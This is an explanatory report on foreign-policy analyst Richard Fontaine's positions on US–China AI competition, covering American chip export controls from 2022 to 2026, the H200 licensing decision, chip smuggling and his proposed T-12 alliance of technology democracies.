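# Richard Fontaine's views on US–China AI competition, export controls and compute

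## Who Richard Fontaine is and how US chip controls have changed

Richard Fontaine is an American foreign policy analyst and the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He writes mainly about American strategy, including the technology contest with China. His work on that contest covers which countries should work together on technology, whether the United States should sell China AI chips, and how far the two rivals can cooperate on AI safety. Since June 2025 he has also been a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that selects members of the board of the AI company Anthropic. Much of what he argues concerns US controls on chip exports, which have changed direction several times since 2022.

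### Career and outlook

Fontaine worked in diplomacy and defence before turning to technology. He began on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to CNAS (2019), then worked in the State Department's South Asia bureau and the deputy secretary's office. He covered Southeast Asia and the Near East at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He then advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy for more than five years, including during the 2008 presidential campaign, and afterwards became deputy director of the minority staff on the Senate Armed Services Committee. He joined CNAS in 2009 and became its president in 2012 and its chief executive in 2019.

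His current CNAS biography, *Richard Fontaine*, adds two details relevant to his view of China. He sat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leadership, from 2021 to 2025. He also wrote *Lost Decade*, a book about the American "pivot" to Asia and the growth of Chinese power, with former ambassador Robert Blackwill. His career has been in alliances, military power and Asia rather than in technical work, so he is unlikely to see chips as products first and a matter of state second.

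CNAS produces research and policy proposals on national security and defence, and describes itself as bipartisan. That description has some basis, as the board members who welcomed Fontaine's appointment in 2019 included Richard Armitage, a deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, and Michèle Flournoy, who held a senior Pentagon post under Barack Obama.

The think tank's researchers also write about chips under their own names, and this report does not treat their papers or comments as evidence of Fontaine's views. When the government tightened its controls in 2023, for example, the CNAS senior fellow Vivek Chilukuri told the trade newsletter WTTL that the United States "can slow, but not stop, China's advancements". Fontaine may well agree, but this report attributes to him only what he has signed, alone or with a co-author, and what others quote him directly as saying. When he signs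 a joint work, he endorses its argument, though readers can seldom tell which author contributed which part.

### Compute, AI chips and export controls

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of data until its output is useful. Running the finished model is called inference. Both require simple arithmetic repeated an immense number of times, and AI chips are processors built to do many of those calculations at once. The Californian company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. Its H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and its Blackwell generation is newer and more powerful.

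A large model needs thousands of chips working together, so how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with neighbouring chips matters as well as how fast it calculates. American regulators measure calculating speed by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

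Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the controls on chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau may review a licence application under a "presumption of denial", which means the exporter should expect a refusal, or under "case-by-case review", which means the outcome is open.

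The bureau's foreign direct product rule extends American law to chips made abroad if the maker used certain American software, technology or equipment. Without that rule, the controls would not cover most of the trade, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

AI depends on data and algorithms as well as chips, but chips are the target of controls mostly because they are easier for a government to restrict. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy. Researchers publish a good deal of both, and engineers who change jobs take their methods with them. Chips have to be physically moved across borders, and only a handful of factories can make advanced ones. A serious buyer also needs tens of thousands of them, which is hard to hide.

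The advantage is only relative, though, because traders can smuggle chips and companies can rent time on chips in foreign data centres without importing any. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes renting as the "path of least resistance" for buyers whom the controls shut out.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They required licences to export the most powerful computing chips to China and to send items bound for Chinese supercomputers. To limit China's ability to make such chips itself, they also restricted manufacturing equipment and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories working above set technical levels, such as those making logic chips at 16 or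 14 nanometres or below. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China was using these chips for weapons, faster military decisions and surveillance of its own citizens. The controls came the month before ChatGPT's release and the public excitement about generative AI.

The 2022 rule identified a restricted chip partly by its "interconnect bandwidth", the speed of its links to other chips, so a designer could slow the links, keep the calculating power and go on selling to China. On October 17, 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that test. According to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance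 density", which was intended to prevent further workarounds. Exporters had to notify the government before selling chips just below the thresholds. The licence requirement also covered deliveries anywhere in the world to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and sorted countries into tiers (Covington, 2025). The United States and 18 allies and partners could trade almost freely. Licence applications for China and other countries under an American arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 chips rated at 16,000 TPP each, and data-centre operators that passed a security review had further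 routes to obtain chips. The rule also extended controls beyond hardware to computer files containing the weights of some advanced models.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the burdens on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries given "second-tier status". The formal repeal came eighteen months after the announcement.

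Meanwhile the new administration had tightened the controls on China itself. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to sell there legally. On April 9, 2025 the government told the company that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the chip's fast connections had raised fears that Chinese buyers would build supercomputers from it. The restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025).

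In July 2025 the administration reversed course and told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales. In August it added the condition that Nvidia hand over 15% of the revenue. The government had presented the control as a security measure in April, but an exporter could now satisfy it partly by paying.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further, announcing that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Blackwell chips were still not allowed. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which until then had been the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy.

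The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met a list of conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
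- The sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample of the chips there, before export, to confirm their performance.

The government collects its 25% through the testing condition, which requires chips from Taiwan to enter the United States on their way to China. Tang and Tran explain that the chips incur a 25% tariff on entry. They cite other researchers' estimate that the volume cap would allow just under a million H200s to go to China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. They doubt that the customer screening will work, because American officials have few ways to check what happens to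 a chip inside China.

### The position in December 2026

Some of the licensed chips have arrived, but far fewer than the rule permits. On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", in the words of AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. The obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), relaying the Financial Times.

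Many of the chips seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 were in storage there in November, waiting for Beijing's approval. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland, so whether those chips have "reached China" depends on whose rules one applies.

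The figures are also hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25. That would be $4,000 apiece if spread over 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200. Either most of the stockpile does not appear in those sales or the estimate is too high. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume.

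Washington has begun tightening its controls again. A rule on rented compute took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 750 chips scoring 16,000 each. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the other main changes. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require licences unless the customer is American-owned, because of the risk that chips will be re-exported. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Department did not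 write the rule; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Licensed sales account for only some of the chips reaching China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, while maintaining that the company had complied with the law. The number of smuggled chips is unclear, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that the hearings failed to settle it.

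McGuire also describes how a business can avoid a rule based on where a company is headquartered. Three weeks after the October 2023 update, a newly formed company in Singapore took ownership of a cloud firm named Megaspeed. Megaspeed then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which sellers shipped without a licence because the customer was Singaporean on paper. Investigators are still trying to establish whether Nvidia knew of any diversion to China.

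Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

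## His case for a technology alliance of democracies

In October 2020, two years before the first broad controls on AI chips, Fontaine and Jared Cohen proposed that twelve democracies form a club, the T-12, to coordinate their technology policies. Cohen had worked on the State Department's policy planning staff under Hillary Clinton. Fontaine had earlier argued for exporting some technology more freely. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Cohen and Fontaine, 2020), covers topics from facial recognition to digital currencies, and only a small part of it is about chips.

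### From internet freedom to repression by AI

In *Internet Freedom* (2011), a CNAS report from the year of the Arab Spring, Fontaine and the CNAS researcher Will Rogers wanted the United States to help people speak freely online when their governments used the internet to control them. American export controls hindered this. Read strictly, they required websites that hosted free, open-source code to block visitors from sanctioned countries. One developer with State Department funding received a licence to supply Iranians with a tool for evading censorship, while a developer of the same tool without that funding did not. Fontaine and Rogers recommended relaxing the controls but keeping safeguards for national security.

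They were cautious about restricting sales to repressive governments. They wanted Congress to stop companies from giving dissidents' private data to autocrats who clearly meant to silence them, but asked only that companies disclose sales of equipment likely to aid serious repression. They also doubted that leaving a market always helps the people there. When Google left mainland China, much of its share went to Baidu, which censored its results more strictly. People who favour selling AI chips to China now argue similarly that Chinese firms will fill the gap if American ones leave.

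The 2011 report also proposed a core group of democracies to defend internet freedom, open to any democracy that wished to join. Internet freedom became harder to promote after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government. CNAS's *Reenergizing the Internet Freedom Agenda in a Post-Snowden Era* (2014) summarizes Fontaine's policy brief on the problem, which called for principles on surveillance, more transparency and the use of trade agreements. Export controls are not among the recommendations in that summary.

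By 2019 he had turned to what autocrats could do with AI. In *The Autocrat's New Tool Kit*, a Wall Street Journal essay, Fontaine and Frederick (2019) predicted propaganda tailored automatically to whole populations, bots that would pass for people, and software that could score citizens' loyalty from what they wrote. They expected China to use such tools at home and sell them abroad. The Chinese company CloudWalk had already sold Zimbabwe a facial-recognition system that would send data on millions of faces back to China, where the company could use it to improve its algorithms.

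In the essay, Fontaine and Kara Frederick, a CNAS fellow who had worked at Facebook, described AI chips as another aid to surveillance because they would help governments sift huge amounts of data. They proposed sanctions on people and groups that used the new tools for repression, and tougher consequences for companies complicit in gross abuses, but did not suggest withholding the chips.

Later research supports part of their warning about exports. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter studied countries that received technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and estimated how much digital repression they would have had without it. The technology made repression easier in autocracies but had no detectable effect in democracies, perhaps because democracies are more likely to have laws protecting privacy. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the buyer,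 which is a problem for a policy aimed mainly at the seller.

### The argument for the T-12

In their 2020 essay, Cohen and Fontaine turned this concern about repression into an argument about power. They argue that whoever shapes how the world uses new technologies, such as AI, biotechnology, quantum computers and advanced phone networks, will gain an advantage in wealth, military strength and political influence that lasts for decades. They offer little evidence that the advantage would last that long, and by their own account, democracies led at the start of the digital age but autocracies caught up. The claim is more plausible for rules and infrastructure than for inventions, because early sellers can influence how buyers use a technology, and a country that has built its phone network around one supplier will find it expensive to switch.

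Cohen and Fontaine described China as a technological peer of the United States. They thought it had moved ahead in facial and voice recognition, 5G, digital payments, quantum communications and commercial drones. They thought the United States still had an advantage in AI and semiconductor production, but that China had the better overall strategy for using them. They gave no measurements for these rankings, and the categories overlap, since facial and voice recognition are uses of AI. Crediting the United States with an advantage in semiconductor production was also generous, because the most advanced chips were made in Taiwan.

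They had better evidence that democracies coordinated poorly. The United States banned Huawei from its 5G network and threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that used the company's equipment, yet Canada and South Korea were still considering it. When Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, only the United States retaliated. The major democracies did act together after Russia annexed Crimea and poisoned a former intelligence officer in Britain, imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats. Meanwhile, autocracies were working on common technology rules through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia.

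Cohen and Fontaine concluded from this that democracies needed a standing forum, which is the weakest step in their argument. Democracies responded jointly over Crimea without a new forum, so the lack of one may not explain why they split over Huawei. By Cohen and Fontaine's own account, governments also saw no cheap supplier that could provide everything Huawei did. Meetings alone would not have changed that, but the proposed joint loan fund and support for rival suppliers might have, if members had been willing to pay.

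Speaking for himself at a CNAS event on October 21, 2020, Fontaine put the stakes more starkly. He warned that democracies might have to compromise their goals, their values and "maybe even some of their sovereignty" to get by, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). In December he told Politico that the world had "probably" reached the point where only a club could contain or outpace China's technological ambitions, according to Heath's *Russia is winning the Arctic long game* (2020). Containing China and outpacing it are different aims, and the brief item does not show which he preferred.

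### Members, tasks and the place of chips

Cohen and Fontaine looked for countries with leading technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy. They chose the United States as arguably still the leading technological power, and France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom for their large economies and strong technology industries. They also included Australia, Canada and South Korea, which had smaller economies but were important in technology; Finland and Sweden, which were strong in telecommunications and engineering; and India and Israel, which had start-ups with global reach. The group would grow to about 20 within five years. Candidates included Italy, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, as well as Taiwan if diplomats could work around its disputed status.

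Their model was the G-7, which grew out of an informal meeting of four finance ministers in the White House library in 1973. As evidence that informal groups can achieve things, they cited the G-8 summits after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which led to hardened cockpit doors and the screening of cargo at major ports. Like the G-7, the T-12 would have no large secretariat and no promise of mutual defence. Leaders or ministers would meet, probably once a year, and invite companies to some sessions, while working groups of officials, businesses and researchers prepared recommendations.

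The T-12 would begin by sharing information on supply chains, the risks of Chinese 5G and the theft of intellectual property. Members would then agree on how to use new technologies. Police might use facial recognition to secure a large event, for example, but not to intimidate a population. Members would also coordinate their research spending and harmonize their export controls on cyber-surveillance tools.

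Chips appear mostly in the later and more ambitious tasks. The group could adopt joint export controls on the equipment and technology for making semiconductors, where its members were well ahead of China. It could also fund research into new kinds of microelectronics and set up a consortium to move chip production from China to a member country, sharing a cost that the authors estimated in the billions of dollars. They did not propose restricting sales of finished AI chips, later a central part of the October 2022 controls.

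The original list of twelve members did not suit these plans very well. It left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, which an alliance designed around chips would have included from the start. Cohen and Fontaine omitted the Netherlands even though they note that American, Dutch and Japanese firms controlled a part of the semiconductor market that China hoped to take from them.

At the October event, Fontaine included "multilateral export controls" in what he called a straightforward and pragmatic agenda, and left joint research and investment for later. He may have become keener on controls, but he did not say which goods they would cover, and the essay had already included controls on surveillance tools among the early steps.

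### Objections to the club

Fontaine raised three objections at the same event: that enough international groups existed already, that democracies disagreed too much about privacy and free speech, and that an exclusive club would provoke autocracies. He thought all three fell short given the stakes, but did not answer them in detail. The essay goes further, noting that the G-7 lacked important technology powers, the G-20 included China and Russia, and the 37-member Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was too large. The authors conceded that China and Russia would probably see the T-12 as a threat, but expected disunity to do more harm.

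They had less to say about disagreement among democracies, which is the more serious problem. The case of surveillance tools shows that a shared forum does not ensure coordinated action. Governments already had one in the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agreed on new controls in 2013. According to Lawfare, the European Union put them into effect fairly quickly, while objections from industry and security researchers delayed the United States.

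Cohen and Fontaine wanted to admit individual European states "without the complexity" of including the European Union. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who also spoke at the CNAS event, worried that admitting only some member states would weaken the union. She preferred a coalition based on democratic rules for technology to one based on technical strength. Feldstein wrote in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* that most authority over digital policy had passed from national governments to the union, so choosing two or three of its members reflected a poor understanding of how it worked.

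Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, also thought the agenda too broad. He argued that a group meant to hold back China's technology would focus on intelligence and export controls, while one meant to spread democratic norms would focus on diplomacy, and that a single club would struggle to do both. The inclusion of Israel supports his point. It has a strong technology industry, but Cohen and Fontaine acknowledge that the Israeli firm NSO Group sold phone surveillance tools to autocracies. Feldstein also complained that the club would shut out undecided countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil. This objection is weaker because the essay names Kenya and Brazil as future members, although they would join after the founders had set the agenda.

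In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), Webster and Sherman do not mention the T-12, but they criticize the move towards "clubs of techno-democracies or techno-autocracies". They argue that separate networks would require duplicating complex supply chains at great expense and would not stop cyberattacks between the blocs. Countries that depended less on each other would also have less reason to hold back from crippling attacks on each other's infrastructure. Webster and Sherman add that being based in a democracy does not make a company ethical, and they want Washington to begin with a domestic privacy law.

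The T-12 would not have split the internet in two, so part of this criticism does not apply to it. But moving chip production, replacing Huawei, preparing a 6G alternative and building a digital currency around the dollar would together have separated the US and Chinese economies considerably, and Cohen and Fontaine never add up the cost. The argument that interdependence encourages restraint is plausible but unproven. Webster and Sherman give no example of an attack that interdependence prevented, and a country that relies on a rival's equipment also gives that rival leverage over it.

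Events since then have gone partly against them, as Washington and Beijing have both limited the trade in AI chips. But smuggling and rented compute show that, as they expected, the two sides are hard to separate completely. They also accepted narrow restrictions for security reasons, so their dispute with Fontaine is over how many technologies those restrictions should cover.

### What governments built instead

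No government created the T-12, although the Biden administration showed some interest in the idea. In *Democracy's Digital Defenses*, Frederick and Fontaine (2021) welcomed reports that the president was considering a coalition of techno-democracies. That July, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that democracies "have to pass the tech test together", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

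Smaller arrangements followed. In September 2021 the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) issued joint principles on technology. The same month the United States and the European Union launched a Trade and Technology Council, which avoided the problem Schaake and Feldstein had identified by dealing with the union as a whole. Britain had already promoted a group of ten democracies, the D-10, to find alternatives to Huawei. These arrangements were much the kind of patchwork Cohen and Fontaine had hoped to replace. In 2023 the German Marshall Fund was still calling for a new technology task force of democracies and allies.

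Governments made more progress on export controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia together, without waiting for agreement in bodies such as Wassenaar. Wolf and Weinstein took this as proof that allies could change their laws to control goods that the existing regimes did not list. Washington acted alone on chips in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The T-12's most important chip proposal came about at least partly through bargaining among these three countries, although the Netherlands was not on the original list of twelve.

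Fontaine also misjudged how firmly the idea would take hold in Washington. In October 2020 he said an alliance of technology democracies could take root whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden won the election. The United States has since decided to withdraw from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that the State Department helped create and that closely resembles the one Fontaine and Rogers asked for in 2011. The Bush Center's *Global internet freedom needs a champion* urges Washington to reconsider and to resume the internet freedom grants that the State Department paused in 2025.

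## Chip export controls and the US lead in compute

Fontaine has published little about the AI chip controls that Washington introduced two years after he and Cohen proposed the T-12. He has no known essay devoted to chips and no known press comment on whether Nvidia should sell the H20 or H200 to China. He may have discussed the controls in testimony or interviews, but his known writing mentions them only briefly, mostly in discussions of allies.

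### What Fontaine has said

Fontaine's most direct remarks are in *The Myth of Neutrality* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay in which he argued that Washington and Beijing were already forcing other countries to take sides on particular issues, despite American officials' reassurances. Chips were one of his main examples. Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to match its 2022 controls. China barred the American chipmaker Micron from important infrastructure projects, and Washington asked South Korea not to make up the shortfall. China then restricted exports of metals used in chipmaking.

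Fontaine expected technology supply chains to produce the hardest of these choices. He wrote that the Biden administration's goal of outpacing China in chips, AI and several other fields would require building up American capacity and limiting China's ability to get ahead. This describes what the goal required and does not plainly endorse the controls. But he went on to advise Washington on how to run a chip coalition without questioning whether it should have one, which suggests that he accepted some controls as necessary.

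Fontaine argued that Washington should identify the areas with the greatest security risk, help its partners develop alternatives in those areas, and avoid requests that would damage their trade with China. A chip coalition would sometimes make such requests unavoidable, but it should intrude as little as possible. He thought modest demands would win the United States more support for export controls and for screening investment in China. He cited the example of Huawei, where American threats over the company's equipment had not worked, but offering countries a realistic alternative had made some reconsider.

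By that standard, the AI Diffusion Rule was too demanding, since it limited how many chips even many friendly countries could buy. This is an inference from his principle, and he is not known to have said it.

*Lost Decade*, Fontaine's 2024 book with Blackwill, covers 2011 to 2021. *The U.S. Pivot to Asia and American Grand Strategy* (2024), an excerpt from the book, makes nine recommendations, including a bigger defence budget, a return to Pacific trade agreements and the transfer of forces from Europe and the Middle East. Chip controls are not among the nine. Fontaine and Blackwill count the $50 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS Act, the American programme of subsidies for chip factories, as one of several positive but insufficient steps. They also want the United States to "de-risk" its economic ties with China, by which they mean finding other suppliers where dependence on China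 is dangerous, whereas export controls deny China what it needs from America.

A history of 2011 to 2021 can reasonably omit controls introduced in 2022, but the book's recommendations are meant for the present. Fontaine's interviews about the book also pass over the controls. In Kuo's *The ‘Lost Decade’ of the US Pivot to Asia* (2024), he discussed the nine recommendations without mentioning chips. In Manea's *Interview with Ambassador Robert Blackwill and Richard Fontaine* (2024), he placed economic and technology issues "at the heart of competition with China" and praised the Biden administration for building up American strength in particular technologies. In the transcript of *The U.S. Pivot to Asia, With Robert D. Blackwill and Richard Fontaine*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he discussed the navy, trade pacts and Ukraine, but not chips. He seems to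 regard chip controls as a secondary instrument in a contest that military power, trade and alliances will mostly decide.

Two of the book's principles nevertheless bear on chips. Blackwill and Fontaine want Washington to concentrate on issues where a rival could badly damage American interests and gain a lot for itself, and advanced AI chips seem to qualify. They also want Washington to make clear that it "does not seek to suppress China's rise" and is aiming for a long-term equilibrium. That is hard to reconcile with controls designed to keep China behind in AI, unless the controls are narrow enough to leave the rest of China's economy alone. In 2020 Fontaine left it unclear whether he wanted to contain China's technology or outpace it, but in the book he leans towards outpacing it.

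### The argument for controls

Fontaine's colleagues at CNAS have written about chips at length. *Sharper* (2025), CNAS's digest of its work on chips and export controls, includes a report by Janet Egan on the contest over compute, a brief by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist on smuggling, and a podcast in which Geoffrey Gertz and Liza Tobin discuss the H20 chip. In November 2026, Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri wrote about the scandal at Nvidia. Fontaine is not credited as an author on any of these works.

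The usual case for controls has four premises, and he has committed himself to them to very different degrees.

| Premise | Fontaine's signed work | CNAS colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute | No clear statement found | Egan starts from this premise |
| China cannot make enough good chips | Partly: in 2020 he and Cohen credited the United States with an advantage in semiconductors, and the T-12 countries with a clear lead in chipmaking equipment | CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) rates the H200 well above Chinese chips |
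| Denying China chips slows its AI | Implied in 2023, when he wrote that outpacing China requires limiting it | Chilukuri said controls could slow China but not stop it |
| The delay is worth the cost | Only with conditions: keep demands on allies few and narrow | Egan favours keeping the controls and perhaps expanding them |

Other analysts supply much of the evidence for the first two premises. In work published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that compute is likely to decide the contest because developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. When he wrote, Huawei's new Ascend 950PR was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

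Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, rejects that claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huang has an interest in the question, because the closer China is to making equivalent chips, the less Washington gains by stopping Nvidia from selling its own. Feith's comparison is also more specific than Huang's, though it covers the power of each chip and not how many each side can produce.

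The fourth premise depends on how valuable a delay is. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the debate over controls. A lead of a few months at the right time could grow into a large one if progress compounds in this way, but would matter very little if rivals can soon copy each advance. Fontaine's conditions address the burden of controls on allies, but not the value of a delay.

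### How much better is the H200?

The H200 shows how much the second premise depends on which chips are compared. A speaker at a CFR media briefing called it six times better than the best chip available to China. That is right if "available" means American chips that Chinese companies could legally import, because the best of those was the H20. But Chinese companies can also buy from Huawei, and by commonly cited specifications the H200 has only about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C.

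A Chinese company would need about 600,000 H20s to match the processing power of 100,000 H200s, but only about 132,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales was therefore a huge concession compared with the H20, but a smaller one compared with the 910C, because it let China buy a chip only moderately better than what it could make, with the money going to Nvidia instead of Huawei.

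As long as Huawei can't meet demand and sells every chip it makes, an H200 adds to China's compute instead of just replacing a 910C, so the number of H200s sold matters more than the 32% figure from the comparison of the two chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that filling the American quota of H200s would at least triple China's supply of such chips in 2026. The 32% figure also leaves out memory speed, the links between chips and software quality, which all affect how much useful work a large cluster does.

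Supporters of sales prefer to compare the H200 with what American companies use. According to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, the Trump administration planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips. China could then gain a great deal of compute and still trail the United States. That could be acceptable if the controls are meant to preserve America's lead, but not if they are meant to deny China particular military or surveillance abilities, because an older chip may be good enough for those.

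### Would China become self-reliant faster?

Critics of the controls argue that they help the industry they are meant to hold back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively and will eventually weaken American leadership. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that the restrictions speed up China's rise because buyers who would prefer American chips have to turn to domestic ones. The administration made a similar case for selling the H200. According to Semafor, it hoped to keep Chinese companies "hooked" on American technology and took Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips as a sign that the plan would work.

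Supporters of controls reply that China had already chosen self-reliance. An article in The Wall Street Journal (2025), which CNAS reposted, says Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted its chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and shuts foreign companies out as domestic ones improve. It is also unclear whether customers would stay dependent on Nvidia. Another article reposted by CNAS, from Just Security (2025), argues that if AI labs under no political pressure can move away from Nvidia's technology, Chinese labs with a national incentive to do so probably can too.

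ITIF's own evidence fits this reply fairly well. The think tank notes that China told its companies to stop buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington had reopened H20 sales. If Beijing rejects the chips even when it can buy them, allowing sales has only a limited effect on how self-reliant China tries to become. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes a two-track policy in which Chinese officials told labs to run their models on domestic chips while considering whether to let them have H200s for advanced research. On that account, American sales would tide China over until its own chips were good enough.

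The critics still have a point about demand. A Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia chips becomes a customer for Huawei, and those sales pay for better designs. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or production capacity. If they lack capacity, extra orders will not lead to many more chips, and controls on chipmaking equipment will matter more than controls on chips. Cohen and Fontaine proposed equipment controls in 2020, so this objection is weaker against Fontaine's position than against a policy that restricts only chips.

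### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

Some of the best evidence that chips are evading the controls comes from the controls' supporters. Grunewald and Fist concluded in their brief that smuggling had probably undermined the controls significantly, and CNAS adds that the government has put too few resources into stopping it. The scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 renewed debate over whether Washington does enough to keep advanced chips out of China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026).

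Analysts draw different lessons from the leaks. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, blame Washington for protecting loopholes while claiming to want to win the AI race. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, prefers targeted enforcement, fearing that sweeping new restrictions would hurt American chipmakers and help their Chinese competitors. They could agree on catching smugglers but differ over whether to widen the rules as well.

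Smuggling weakens the third premise, since China gets some of the chips that the controls are supposed to deny it. But it also supports the second, because buyers would have little reason to take legal risks for Nvidia chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

### What do American companies lose?

The controls cost American chipmakers revenue, as Nvidia's lost H20 sales showed. Brookings argues that sales to China help sustain American leadership in AI and that the United States should try to be the world's preferred supplier. The claim about revenue is more convincing than the claim about influence. A company that depends on foreign chips may be slow to leave its supplier, but as the article in The Wall Street Journal points out, the Chinese state has spent decades deliberately replacing foreign suppliers.

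Some analysts featured by CNAS have suggested a compromise in which American companies rent chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them. The supplier would keep the hardware and could cut off access, while still earning money from the Chinese market. The US government has since restricted rented compute as well.

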